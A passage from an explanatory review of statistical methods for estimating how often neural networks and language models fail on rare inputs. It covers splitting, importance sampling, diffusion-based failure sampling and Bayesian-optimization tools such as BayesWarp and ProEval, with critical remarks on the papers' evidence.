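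These figures are optimistic, since copies of the same survivor still resemble each other after 100 moves. If the 1,000 inputs were equivalent to only 100 independent ones at every level after the first, the relative error in the one-in-a-million case would be about 68%. More moves reduce the resemblance but require more runs. With 1,000 moves per input, splitting would need 6 million runs, and its advantage over plain sampling would shrink from a factor of 31 to a factor of 3.

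### Tests against formal verification and on larger networks

Formal verification means trying to prove that no input in a given region violates a specified property. Webb and colleagues compared their method with formal verification on a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier verification had shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not.

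With 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 moves, splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling with 10 billion tests missed eight of them. By the rule of three, those eight probably have error probabilities below three in 10 billion. Both methods returned zero for the other 328, but this was guaranteed because there were no violations to find.

A typical splitting run took 3 seconds and a typical plain sampling run took 3 minutes, but the two weren't equally accurate. For a one-in-a-million violation, splitting with these settings has a relative error of about 7% at best. Plain sampling reaches 7% with 185 million tests, which would also take about 3 seconds at the speed of the 10-billion-test runs. So splitting's advantage was on the rarer violations, including the eight that plain sampling missed.

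No proof was available for larger networks, so Webb and colleagues checked their estimates against plain sampling wherever errors were common enough. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more moves. The graphics processor had enough memory for only 300 inputs at a time on the largest network, a DenseNet with about two million parameters. Splitting still agreed with plain sampling on this network and took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate instead of an hour. However, 300 inputs would give a relative error of about 42% for a one-in-a-million event even if they were perfectly independent. For errors too rare for plain sampling, the only check was that the estimates settled as the number of moves grew.

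An estimate of μ can also reveal changes in robustness that a yes-or-no verdict would not. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit-recognition network over 100 rounds of a training method that defends against pixel changes of up to 0.1. Judging by the median over 50 images, the training also made the network more robust to changes of up to 0.2, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds.

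### When the search finds no violation

If splitting finds a failing input, anyone can confirm the error by running the network on that input. Splitting returns zero when its running estimate falls below P_min before enough inputs have reached a score of zero. In the training experiment, P_min was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Webb and colleagues point out that, had the algorithm continued, its final estimate would be guaranteed to be smaller than P_min. This guarantee applies only to the estimate, and the true μ can be far larger.

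Suppose the network errs in a small pocket of inputs with a total probability of one in 100,000, and the inputs around the pocket have very low scores. Elsewhere, scores rise smoothly towards −0.1 but never reach zero. With 1,000 starting inputs, there is a 1% chance that one lands in the pocket. In the other 99% of runs, the chains climb towards −0.1 and can't cross the low-scoring region around the pocket. The running estimate then falls tenfold at every level until the algorithm returns zero.

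In the 1% of runs that start with an input in the pocket, that input has about 10 copies after the first level and about 100 after the second, and the algorithm stops with an estimate of about one in 1,000. The average over many runs is correct, because 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000. But each run either overestimates the probability by a factor of about 100 or misses the errors altogether.

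Repeating the run may not reveal the problem. Webb and colleagues ran their estimates 30 times and the results barely varied, which is good evidence that the chains behaved consistently. But in the pocket example, all 30 runs would give an estimate of zero about 74% of the time.

Plain sampling is worse at estimating very small probabilities but much less likely to mislead. If the tester had used the same 600,000 network runs on random inputs, about six would have hit the pocket. If none had failed, the rule of three would have given a 95% upper limit of one in 200,000 on the error probability, whatever the shape of the error regions. In a splitting run, the rule applies only to the 1,000 starting inputs, which gives a limit of 0.3%. A careful tester would therefore use both methods and report the limit from plain sampling separately.

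A very small μ also doesn't show that a classifier is safe from an attacker. For example, a classifier's score might start at −1 and change by 0.1 times the change in each of 784 pixels, rising with some pixels and falling with the rest. If random noise shifts every pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction, most of the effects cancel, and only about three noisy images in 10 billion reach a score of zero. An attacker who knows which direction raises the score for each pixel can reach zero by shifting each one by 0.013. Webb and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their method for inputs that arise by chance.

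### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the tests from a different distribution q(x), under which errors are common, and corrects for the change by weighting every failing input by p(x)/q(x):

μ ≈ (1/N) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failing inputs among N draws from q).

A good choice of q greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose again that x follows a standard normal distribution, and that the network errs only when x is above 4.75, which happens for about one input in a million. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, half of the draws make the network err, and each of those gets a weight of at most 0.000013. About 100 draws then give a relative error of 23%, which splitting needed 600,000 runs of the network to reach.

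A bad choice of sampling distribution can produce an estimate that is wrong but looks precise. Suppose the network also errs below −4.75, so that μ is twice as large. Draws centred on 4.75 almost never land there, so the tester reports half the true value with a small margin of error. If one draw did land there, its weight of about 5 × 10¹⁴ would dominate the estimate.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, avoid this by finding every region that needs its own centre. They assume that the inputs are normally distributed and that the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. They use a solver for mixed integer programs (optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) to find the most probable failing input, which they call a dominating point. When the noise in every input value is equal and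 independent, they draw a plane through that point perpendicular to the line from the mean, and treat all failing inputs beyond the plane as covered. The solver then finds the most probable uncovered failing input, and they repeat this until none is left. The sampling distribution q is an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each dominating point.

The search for dominating points ends with a proof that the list is complete, and it uses no Markov chain. A network with no failing inputs would give an empty list at the first step, so the method is a form of formal verification and has the same difficulty with large networks. Bai and colleagues found 217 dominating points around a single test case for a network that classifies telescope images from summary measurements, with ten inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. Their estimates from 50,000 draws had narrow confidence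 intervals. They call ten inputs relatively high-dimensional, which is far fewer than the 784 in a small digit image.

Bai and colleagues also prove that the method is efficient. As the threshold for an error rises, the number of draws needed to estimate the probability to a given relative error grows at most polynomially, while for plain sampling it grows exponentially. The theorem doesn't directly cover the telescope experiment, where the threshold stayed fixed and the noise became smaller. On two-dimensional test problems, the method beat importance sampling from a uniform distribution, by a margin that grew as errors became rarer. They didn't compare it with splitting.

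### A diffusion model in place of the chain

Splitting uses Markov chains to move samples towards failure, which can be slow when an input is a long sequence of disturbances. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a diffusion model to generate failure samples. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in steps, as most image generators do.

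Like splitting, the method uses a series of levels that move closer to failure. It first trains the diffusion model on ordinary disturbances, each labelled with how close it came to causing a failure. The model then generates disturbances for requested distances between the current level and failure, and a simulator measures how close each one actually comes. The method sets the next level so that the 30% or 50% of these disturbances closest to failure pass it, then retrains the model on all disturbances recorded so far that passed the previous level.

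In plain sampling of a simulated lander with 400 disturbance values, about one flight in 1.8 million missed the pad. Collecting enough of those failures for a reference set took two billion simulations, or 520 days on one processor core. The diffusion model used 100,000 simulations. Two thirds of the flights it then generated were failures, and these covered 88% of the reference set. A reinforcement learning method produced failures in 91% of flights but covered only 3% of the set, because it kept producing nearly the same crash. On a collision-avoidance system for a fighter jet, with 1,200 disturbance values, the diffusion model covered 98% of the reference failures.

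Delecki and colleagues say that chains struggle with problems of this size, but they didn't run one for comparison. They also tested conventional controllers rather than neural networks. Their method produces failures but doesn't estimate μ. The trained model only approximates the distribution above each level, so a tester can't multiply the fractions that pass, as splitting does. Estimating μ from the samples would take importance weights, which require the model's density. This is easier with the normalizing flows in FAMIS, since their density is known.

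### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, extended the problem to networks that generate text. They asked how often a small language model, given a random prompt, would rank one particular token (a word or part of a word) as the most likely to come next. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimators could use only about 65,000 prompts, too few for most of these tokens to rank first even once under plain sampling.

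Two of their four estimators use importance sampling. One changes the probability of each prompt token separately, using gradients to judge which tokens raise the target's score. The other uses Metropolis–Hastings to sample whole prompts from

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(score of the target token on x / T),

where the temperature T sets how strongly q favours high scores. At each step, the chain picks a position in the prompt, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects it.

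The temperature T strongly affects how much of q falls on prompts that produce the target. Suppose the target's score is 2 on almost all prompts and 12 on the one prompt in a million that produces it. That prompt makes up 2% of q at T = 1 and 75% at T = 0.67. Wu and Hilton tuned T on more common tokens, whose probabilities are easier to check.

The other two estimators work without looking for prompts that produce the token. One fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then uses it to estimate the probability that the gap closes. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's final activations into two parts and assumes they are independent. It can then combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones.

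The average losses are below, and lower is better. The loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p here is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Penalizing underestimates more heavily makes sense for safety work.

| Estimator | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
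| Normal distribution fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, Metropolis–Hastings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The Metropolis–Hastings method was clearly the most accurate on the largest model and narrowly the most accurate on the middle one. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which the simpler method ignores. Metropolis–Hastings was still only modestly accurate. Its typical error on the four-layer model, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about five, compared with 14 for a constant guess. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester facing an unknown risk wouldn't have those probabilities.

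The normal distribution hardly improved on a constant guess. Themis fits its normal distributions to internal neurons rather than to a score gap, but this result is direct evidence that a normal fit can be nearly useless for events in the far tail.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for examples, because the search is sometimes hopeless. If a network computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the output as random would immediately give the probability of that output.

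*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also applies splitting, using a model's activations. It moves the samples with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, the gradient-based Markov chain that Dawson and Fan used.

Other recent work fixes the prompt, so that only the model's sampled answer is random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the sampling distribution q is an unsafe copy of the model, with its internal activations altered to make harmful answers more common. With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas plain sampling would usually find no harmful answers.

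Different methods can give widely different estimates for the same prompt. For one prompt in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), direct sampling put the probability at 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many answers in parallel and copies the promising ones, gave an average estimate 70% too high and returned zero in 7.5% of runs. Weighted ensemble sampling, a method related to splitting, was off by 11% to 45% in most versions, depending on which internal activations it used to measure progress.

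Small probabilities matter more when a model answers many queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore separates the risk of the worst single query from the aggregate risk over all queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to commercial models that outsiders can only query. They draw 200 normally distributed numbers and convert them into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a small openly available model. The score is the length of the answer, and an answer of 20,000 tokens or more counts as an error. Each level keeps the 100 highest-scoring of 1,000 prompts and runs a short Metropolis–Hastings chain from each to produce nine new ones. Because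 every state of the chain counts as a sample, a level needs only 900 queries, but neighbouring prompts are more alike than in Webb and colleagues' version.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimated probability of an error was 3.35 × 10⁻⁴, based on 3,700 queries. Plain sampling would have found about one error in that many queries. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%. These figures are for artificial prompts, not what users type, and they depend heavily on how the prompts are made. For example, the estimate for NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B was 54.5% with prompts built from its own vocabulary and 0.93% with prompts built from another model's.

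Eshra and colleagues compared splitting with plain sampling in four settings. In each, the average of five splitting runs fell within the plain estimate's 95% interval. They claim accuracy only for probabilities that plain sampling could check. They warn that ties can bias the estimates. Ties arise because different random numbers can produce the same prompt, and different prompts can produce answers of equal length.

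## When does a Bayesian surrogate model replace the Markov chain?

A Markov chain usually needs thousands of runs of the network. If each run requires a flight simulation, or a long answer that somebody has to grade, the tester may be limited to a few hundred. Bayesian optimization was designed for that situation. It fits a fast statistical model, called a surrogate, to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, says the method works best on problems with fewer than 20 input dimensions, no available gradients, and a budget of typically a few hundred evaluations.

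### Predicted value plus uncertainty

The surrogate is nearly always a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown scores of all inputs as jointly normal. A function called the kernel sets the correlation between any two scores, with higher correlations for inputs that are closer together. Testing one input therefore also changes the predictions for its neighbours.

Suppose the score rises as an input gets closer to an error, and any score of 0.5 or more is an error. Before testing, the tester expects every input to score 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The first test gives 0.30. For a candidate whose score has correlation ρ with the tested one, Bayes' rule gives

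predicted score = 0.10 + ρ × (0.30 − 0.10)

uncertainty = 0.25 × √(1 − ρ²).

A close neighbour with ρ = 0.98 has a predicted score of 0.30 and an uncertainty of 0.05. A more distant candidate with ρ = 0.6 has a predicted score of 0.22 and an uncertainty of 0.20.

An acquisition function decides which one to test. A common choice is the upper confidence bound, which picks the candidate with the highest value of

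predicted score + κ × uncertainty.

*Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) traces the idea to work by Srinivas and colleagues in 2010. With κ = 1, the neighbour gets 0.35 and the distant candidate 0.42, so the search tests the distant one. With κ below 0.53, it would test the neighbour instead. The distant candidate is more likely to reveal an error, because it has an 8% chance of scoring at least 0.5, while the neighbour's chance is about 3 in 100,000. If the distant candidate then scores only 0.12, its uncertainty falls to zero, the predicted scores around it drop, and the search moves elsewhere.

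With many past tests, the same calculation uses a matrix of correlations, but it is still algebra and needs no Markov chain. MCMC can be used for one part, the kernel's settings, such as how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Frazier describes drawing these settings by MCMC and averaging the predictions over them. A tester who uses the best-fitting settings instead does not need MCMC.

### Many errors, but in the wrong proportions

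The upper confidence bound doesn't include p(x), the probability of meeting an input in use. If two kinds of error have the same predicted score and uncertainty, the search ranks them equally, even if one is a thousand times as common as the other. It also has no acceptance step to keep its visits in proportion to p(x) or any other distribution. The share of its tests that fail is therefore a poor guide to how often the network fails in use.

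In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) used flight simulator images to test a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. The search varied only the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests (57%), but the estimated probability of a miss in use was only 0.58%. At that rate, plain sampling would have found about six misses in 999 tests, enough to estimate the probability only to within about 40%.

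To get from one figure to the other, they let the surrogate predict failure or success at every point x of a 500 × 500 grid, and weight each point by p(x):

estimated failure probability = (sum of p(x) over predicted failures) / (sum of p(x) over all points).

This works only if the tests have located the failures. Moss and colleagues therefore alternate among three rules for choosing tests, all of which use p(x). One picks points where the surrogate is most uncertain, another picks points near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and a third draws points from the predicted distribution of failures. They compared the rules on an artificial problem with two square failure regions, allowing 90 tests.

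| Rule | Tests that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain points | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Predicted boundary | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Predicted failures | 70.7% | 21.7% |
| All three in turn | 29.8% | 3.6% |

The rule that found the most failures gave a poor estimate of how likely they were. The boundary rule did worst because, without exploration, it tends to keep picking points at the edge of one region and miss the other.

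On three artificial problems with known answers, the full method came within 1% of the true probability after 999 tests. But the failure regions in those problems filled about 5% or more of the input square, so 999 spread-out tests could hardly have missed them. The surrogate would not include a tiny failure region that lay between the tested points, and the estimate would omit it without warning. The true failure probability of the runway detector is unknown.

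The third rule draws from an approximation of p(x | error), the distribution that a Markov chain would sample. With two inputs, it can evaluate this approximation on a grid and draw from it directly. With 20 inputs, even ten values per input would give 10²⁰ grid points, so the rule would again need a Markov chain or some other sampler. That sampler could run on the surrogate, which takes less compute to evaluate than the network.

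### BayesWarp: reducing an image to a few numbers

A Gaussian process can't easily search over all the pixels of an image, since even a small image of a digit has 784. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents BayesWarp, which changes only the part of an image that most affects the network's decision and describes the change with a few numbers.

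BayesWarp starts from a saliency map and keeps the 10% of pixels with the most influence on the prediction. It discards small isolated groups, draws a box around each remaining group, and merges boxes that overlap or lie close together. It then selects the boxes with the most total saliency, up to a limit of 60% of the image. In a digit image, the top 10% is 78 pixels and a group needs 25 to be kept, so there are at most three boxes.

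The tool lays an n × n grid over this region. Each cell holds an amount to add to the pixels there, with smooth transitions between cells. The grid is 4 × 4 for ImageNet, 2 × 2 for CIFAR-10 and 1 × 1 for MNIST. For MNIST, the surrogate therefore searches over a single number, which makes the whole region brighter or darker.

The search tries to raise the network's confidence in a chosen wrong class, t, relative to its confidence in the original class, o. The objective is

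f = λt − (1 − λ)o, where λ = t / (t + o).

Duan and colleagues describe λ as an adaptive weight that first concentrates on lowering the original class and later shifts to raising the target class. But the weight cancels out:

f = (t² − o²) / (t + o) = t − o.

For example, when t = 0.1 and o = 0.8, λ is 0.11 and the objective is −0.7, which equals 0.1 − 0.8. So the objective is the target class's lead over the original class, and the adaptive weighting adds nothing. The objective is still sensible, since a positive value always means the prediction has changed.

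BayesWarp first targets the wrong class that the network rates most likely for the unaltered seed. When the budget for that class runs out, it returns to the seed and targets the next class. It keeps searching after it finds an error, so one target class can produce many errors. Changing targets should produce more varied errors than always pushing towards the easiest wrong class.

It also leaves few mutations for each class when there are many classes. Dividing 10,000 mutations evenly gives each of the nine wrong digits about 1,111, but each of the 999 wrong ImageNet classes only ten. Ten results are very few for modelling the effect of 16 or more numbers. The pseudocode keeps the results from earlier targets, but those scores measured a different class's lead.

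### Variational inference in place of sampling

The exact formulas for a Gaussian process require inverting a matrix with one row per past test. The computation grows with the cube of the number of tests, so going from 100 tests to 10,000 multiplies it by a million. BayesWarp therefore uses a sparse variational Gaussian process, which summarises the data through a small set of inducing points, 64 for digits and 256 for ImageNet. It assumes that the scores at those points follow a joint normal distribution, and adjusts that distribution's mean and covariance to approximate the true posterior as closely as possible.

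This adjustment uses gradient ascent, not a Markov chain, so it has no effective sample size or Monte Carlo standard error. Running the optimizer longer brings the approximation closer to the best one available with those inducing points, but that best approximation may still differ from the true posterior.

At each step, BayesWarp draws 32 random changes to the grid, ranks them by predicted value plus uncertainty (with κ = 1), and applies the best. It moves to the new image even if the objective falls. If the objective has barely changed, it also adds random noise to the image. The surrogate receives only the grid numbers, so its predictions can't account for this noise.

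The paper's formulas and pseudocode add up changes differently. If the search raises a cell by 0.1 three times, the formulas add 0.3 to the pixels in total, while the pseudocode adds the running total at each step, giving 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. Under the pseudocode, the same grid numbers can represent different images depending on how the search reached them, so a surrogate that predicts scores from those numbers would be unreliable.

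### Six networks and three other tools

Duan and colleagues tested BayesWarp on two networks for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They started from 100 correctly classified training images per dataset and allowed up to 10,000 mutations of each image. They compared BayesWarp with three tools that use information from inside the network. ADAPT increases neuron coverage and adjusts its choice of neurons as it runs. SUNTest, described earlier, targets suspicious neurons. NSGen searches for varied patterns of neuron activation and is designed to preserve the image's meaning.

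The table gives the number of errors, rounded to the nearest ten, and the seconds per error. The BayesWarp figures are for the version that finds salient pixels with SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over several noisy copies of the image.

| Network | BayesWarp | ADAPT | SUNTest | NSGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 3,190 / 0.29 | 1,820 / 0.52 | 1,290 / 1.10 | – |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 3,830 / 0.25 | 1,540 / 0.39 | 1,650 / 0.86 | – |
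| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 4,750 / 0.31 | – | 2,090 / 0.66 | 4,120 / 0.83 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 5,260 / 0.32 | – | 1,980 / 0.86 | 4,090 / 1.09 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 5,750 / 1.77 | 3,940 / 2.07 | – | 4,630 / 2.16 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 5,600 / 1.97 | 2,840 / 2.21 | – | 4,390 / 1.87 |

BayesWarp found the most errors on every network. Its lead over NSGen was 15% to 29%, much smaller than its lead over SUNTest and ADAPT, and NSGen took slightly less time per error on ResNet50. BayesWarp and NSGen both produced at least one error from every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet seed. SUNTest did so for 65% and 59% of the CIFAR-10 seeds, and ADAPT for 81% and 83% of the ImageNet seeds. On digits, BayesWarp produced errors from 47% and 49% of the seeds, compared with 21% and 24% for ADAPT.

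Its errors were also more varied, covering an average of 5 to 6 wrong classes on MNIST, about 8 on CIFAR-10, and 799 and 763 on the two ImageNet networks. ADAPT and SUNTest covered fewer wherever they ran. NSGen also covered fewer on ImageNet but was closer on CIFAR-10.

The table has gaps because each of the other tools ran on only two of the three datasets. Duan and colleagues explain that some tools have rules tied to particular networks, and that adapting those rules could change how the tools behave. Where they couldn't transfer a tool reliably, they used the settings from its original paper and call the result a reference comparison rather than a controlled one. The results table doesn't mark which comparisons are reference comparisons.

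It is also unclear whether the error counts are totals per run or averages per seed. Each figure is an average over five runs, and five whole-number totals couldn't average 3,828.9, the unrounded figure for LeNet-5. But if the counts are averages per seed, 5,754 errors at 1.77 seconds each would take 2.8 hours per seed on VGG19, or nearly 12 days for a single run over 100 seeds. The ambiguity doesn't affect the relative performance of the tools, but it does affect the share of mutations that fail, which for VGG19 would be 58% if the count is per seed and 0.6% if it is a total.

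BayesWarp found more errors than the other tools on all six networks, with lower ordinary neuron coverage. On LeNet-4 it activated 59.8% of the neurons, compared with 74.6% for ADAPT and 71.3% for SUNTest. On ResNet50 it activated 29.7%, compared with 40.8% for NSGen. This agrees with earlier evidence that neuron coverage is a poor guide to errors, although BayesWarp might activate fewer neurons simply because it changes only part of each image. BayesWarp scored higher on coverage of "critical" neurons. These are selected by their gradients, much as BayesWarp selects pixels, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour their tool.

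They also retrained the networks on 1,000 errors from each method, a control that the Themis experiments lacked. BayesWarp's errors improved accuracy the most, but the gains were small: 0.44 percentage points for LeNet-5, 0.41 for ResNet18 and 0.74 for ResNet50.

### An ablation with a suspicious regularity

Duan and colleagues removed parts of BayesWarp one at a time to find out which ones matter. When the tool could change the whole image instead of only the salient region, it found 47% to 60% as many errors as the full version. The altered images also resembled their seeds less.

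In the other test, they kept the region but chose the mutations at random instead of with the surrogate.

| Network | Errors, full method | Errors, random choice | Seeds broken, full / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 | 3,190.4 | 159.5 | 47% / 3% |
| LeNet-5 | 3,828.9 | 191.4 | 49% / 4% |
| VGG16 | 4,752.0 | 237.6 | 100% / 5% |
| ResNet18 | 5,264.6 | 263.2 | 100% / 5% |
| VGG19 | 5,754.1 | 287.7 | 100% / 5% |
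| ResNet50 | 5,604.2 | 280.2 | 100% / 5% |

Taken at face value, this is strong evidence for the surrogate, but in all six rows the random count equals one twentieth of the full count to the last printed digit. The paper doesn't mention this pattern.

Separately measured counts wouldn't agree this closely. Only three to five seeds in 100 broke under random choice, so one seed more or fewer should shift the count by roughly a fifth or more. If each broken seed always produced the same number of errors, the match might make sense on the last four networks, where 5% of the seeds broke, but not on the LeNets, where random choice broke 6% and 8% as many seeds as the full method. The random counts seem to have been calculated by applying a fixed factor to the full ones. Until the raw results explain the pattern, this ablation is weak evidence that the surrogate helps.

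The MNIST digit results are also puzzling because the surrogate searches over only one number. Ten thousand random values would almost certainly hit any stretch of failing values wider than a thousandth of the range. Random choice should therefore break nearly every seed that the surrogate can break by adjusting that number, yet it broke 3% of seeds and the full method broke 47%. The difference must come from something other than the search over that number, perhaps the added noise or the way the pseudocode accumulates changes.

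A comparison with gradient ascent on the same objective would also help. Bayesian optimization is meant for slow systems without gradients, but these networks are fast, and BayesWarp already uses their gradients to find the salient pixels. Following the gradient of t − o within the same region might find as many errors without a surrogate. Duan and colleagues compared BayesWarp with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and found that BayesWarp's errors were more varied and more useful for retraining. But the attacks changed the whole image and had a different goal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the surrogate contributed.

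### What BayesWarp counts as an error

BayesWarp counts any changed prediction as an error. Its seeds are all correctly classified, so the only doubt is whether the alteration changed the image's correct label. Duan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the errors as violations of stability rather than correctness.

They measured how far each image had drifted from its seed using CLIP, a network that scores how similar two images are in content. Similarity was at least 0.8 for 71.3% of BayesWarp's errors, compared with 57.7% for NSGen, 38.1% for SUNTest and 32.4% for ADAPT. If those shares held on every network, counting only errors with a similarity of at least 0.8 would widen BayesWarp's lead over NSGen on VGG16 from 15% to about 42%.

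CLIP similarity can't replace a label, though. A 7 that has lost its horizontal stroke still resembles the original image, but the right answer may now be 1. ImageNet also has many closely related classes, and a small change from one to another may be a minor error or no error. The limits on pixel values are also loose. A pixel can go past either end of the normal range by 10% of that range, so on a scale from 0 to 255 it could reach −25.5 or 280.5, which no ordinary image file can store. Having people label a few hundred randomly chosen errors from each tool would be a more direct check.

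### ProEval: surrogates for generative models

Testing a language model is closer to the problem Bayesian optimization was designed for, because each answer takes time to generate and may need an expensive grader. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses one Gaussian process both to estimate a model's average error rate and to find questions the model gets wrong. The score f(x) is 1 if the model fails on question x and 0 if it succeeds.

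The method is distinctive because it can estimate its prior from other models' results on the same questions. These results show which questions models tend to fail together. Suppose four earlier models answered three questions. Two of them failed A and B but got C right, and the other two failed only C. Every question then has a prior failure rate of 0.5. The covariance is 1/3 between A and B and −1/3 between A and C. If the noise variance is also 1/3 and a new model fails A, its predicted failure rate rises to 0.75 on B and falls to 0.25 on C, before it has answered either.

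To estimate the average error rate, ProEval uses Bayesian quadrature, which treats the average itself as an unknown quantity with a posterior distribution. The estimate is the mean of the predicted scores over all M questions:

estimate = (1/M) × (μ(x₁) + … + μ(x_M)),

and its variance is the average of the posterior covariances over all pairs of questions. ProEval always picks the question that will reduce this variance the most. The variance depends on which questions have been asked but not on the answers, so the tester can choose a whole batch in advance.

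To find failures, ProEval looks for the superlevel set, the inputs whose score is at or above a threshold λ. It keeps the candidates for which

predicted score + β × uncertainty ≥ λ

and picks the most uncertain of them. With λ = 0.5 and β = 2, the distant candidate from the first example qualifies, at 0.62, and the neighbour doesn't, at 0.40. ProEval can also give the selected questions to a language model as examples and ask for a harder one. A further version assigns each new question a topic, so that the generated questions don't all resemble one another.

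These are the average errors, in percentage points, when ProEval estimated the failure rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 1% of the questions in four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Random sampling | Prior from other models' scores | Prior from the questions' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| MMLU (professional law) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 |
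| GQA (questions about images) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 17.7 |

ProEval beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks when its prior came from other models' scores. When it used only the similarity of the questions' text, without further training, it did worse than random sampling on seven of the nine. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the other models' scores. With that prior, choosing the questions actively also gave a lower error than choosing them randomly on seven benchmarks.

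Huang, Zeng and colleagues report that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer questions than other methods to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point, and often needs only one or two. After two answers, the estimate still comes almost entirely from the prior, so the small count mainly shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash fails about as often as the earlier results predict. The counting also stops once the error reaches one point, and a tester can't tell when that happens without already knowing the true rate.

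A model that behaves unusually is harder to estimate, and a badly chosen prior made the error up to 100 times larger. ProEval therefore uses only earlier models with similar results and gives no estimate if it finds fewer than three. Its theoretical error bound doesn't help here because it requires many more earlier models than tested questions. The experiments involved only 16 models, and 1% of StrategyQA is already 16 questions.

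Each search for failures tested 100 questions. When ProEval chose from existing questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 48% of those from StrategyQA and 30% of those from GSM8K, compared with 17.3% and 7% for random choice. For newly written mathematics questions, the failure rate was 31.3% with ProEval's topic-based version and 7.3% with an unguided generator. For new StrategyQA-style questions, the topic-based version's rate was 26%, below the unguided generator's 30.3%, though the failures it found were more diverse. ProEval's other main version, which doesn't assign topics, reached 40.3% on these questions.

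The Gaussian process treats scores of 0 and 1 as if they were normally distributed around a smooth function, so it can predict failure rates below 0 or above 1. A model designed for yes-or-no data would avoid this, but its posterior has no exact formula, so the tester would need MCMC or another approximation. Huang, Zeng and colleagues chose the normal model to keep the algebra exact. They also tried a Gaussian process designed for yes-or-no data, with a simple approximation instead of MCMC. Its estimates were off by 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, another set of mathematics problems. They say this version needs more work before anyone can draw conclusions.

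Newly written questions also need an oracle. ProEval compares the tested model's answer with one from the model that wrote the question, which may itself be wrong. The four co-authors checked 80 generated questions and found that the question writer, Gemini 3 Pro, had answered 72 correctly. On five of the other eight, the tested model gave the same wrong answer, so a real failure counted as a success. On one, the tested model reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and this counted as a failure. The co-authors conclude that the reported failure rates are lower bounds, which is probably true on average but not guaranteed, since correct answers can also count as failures.
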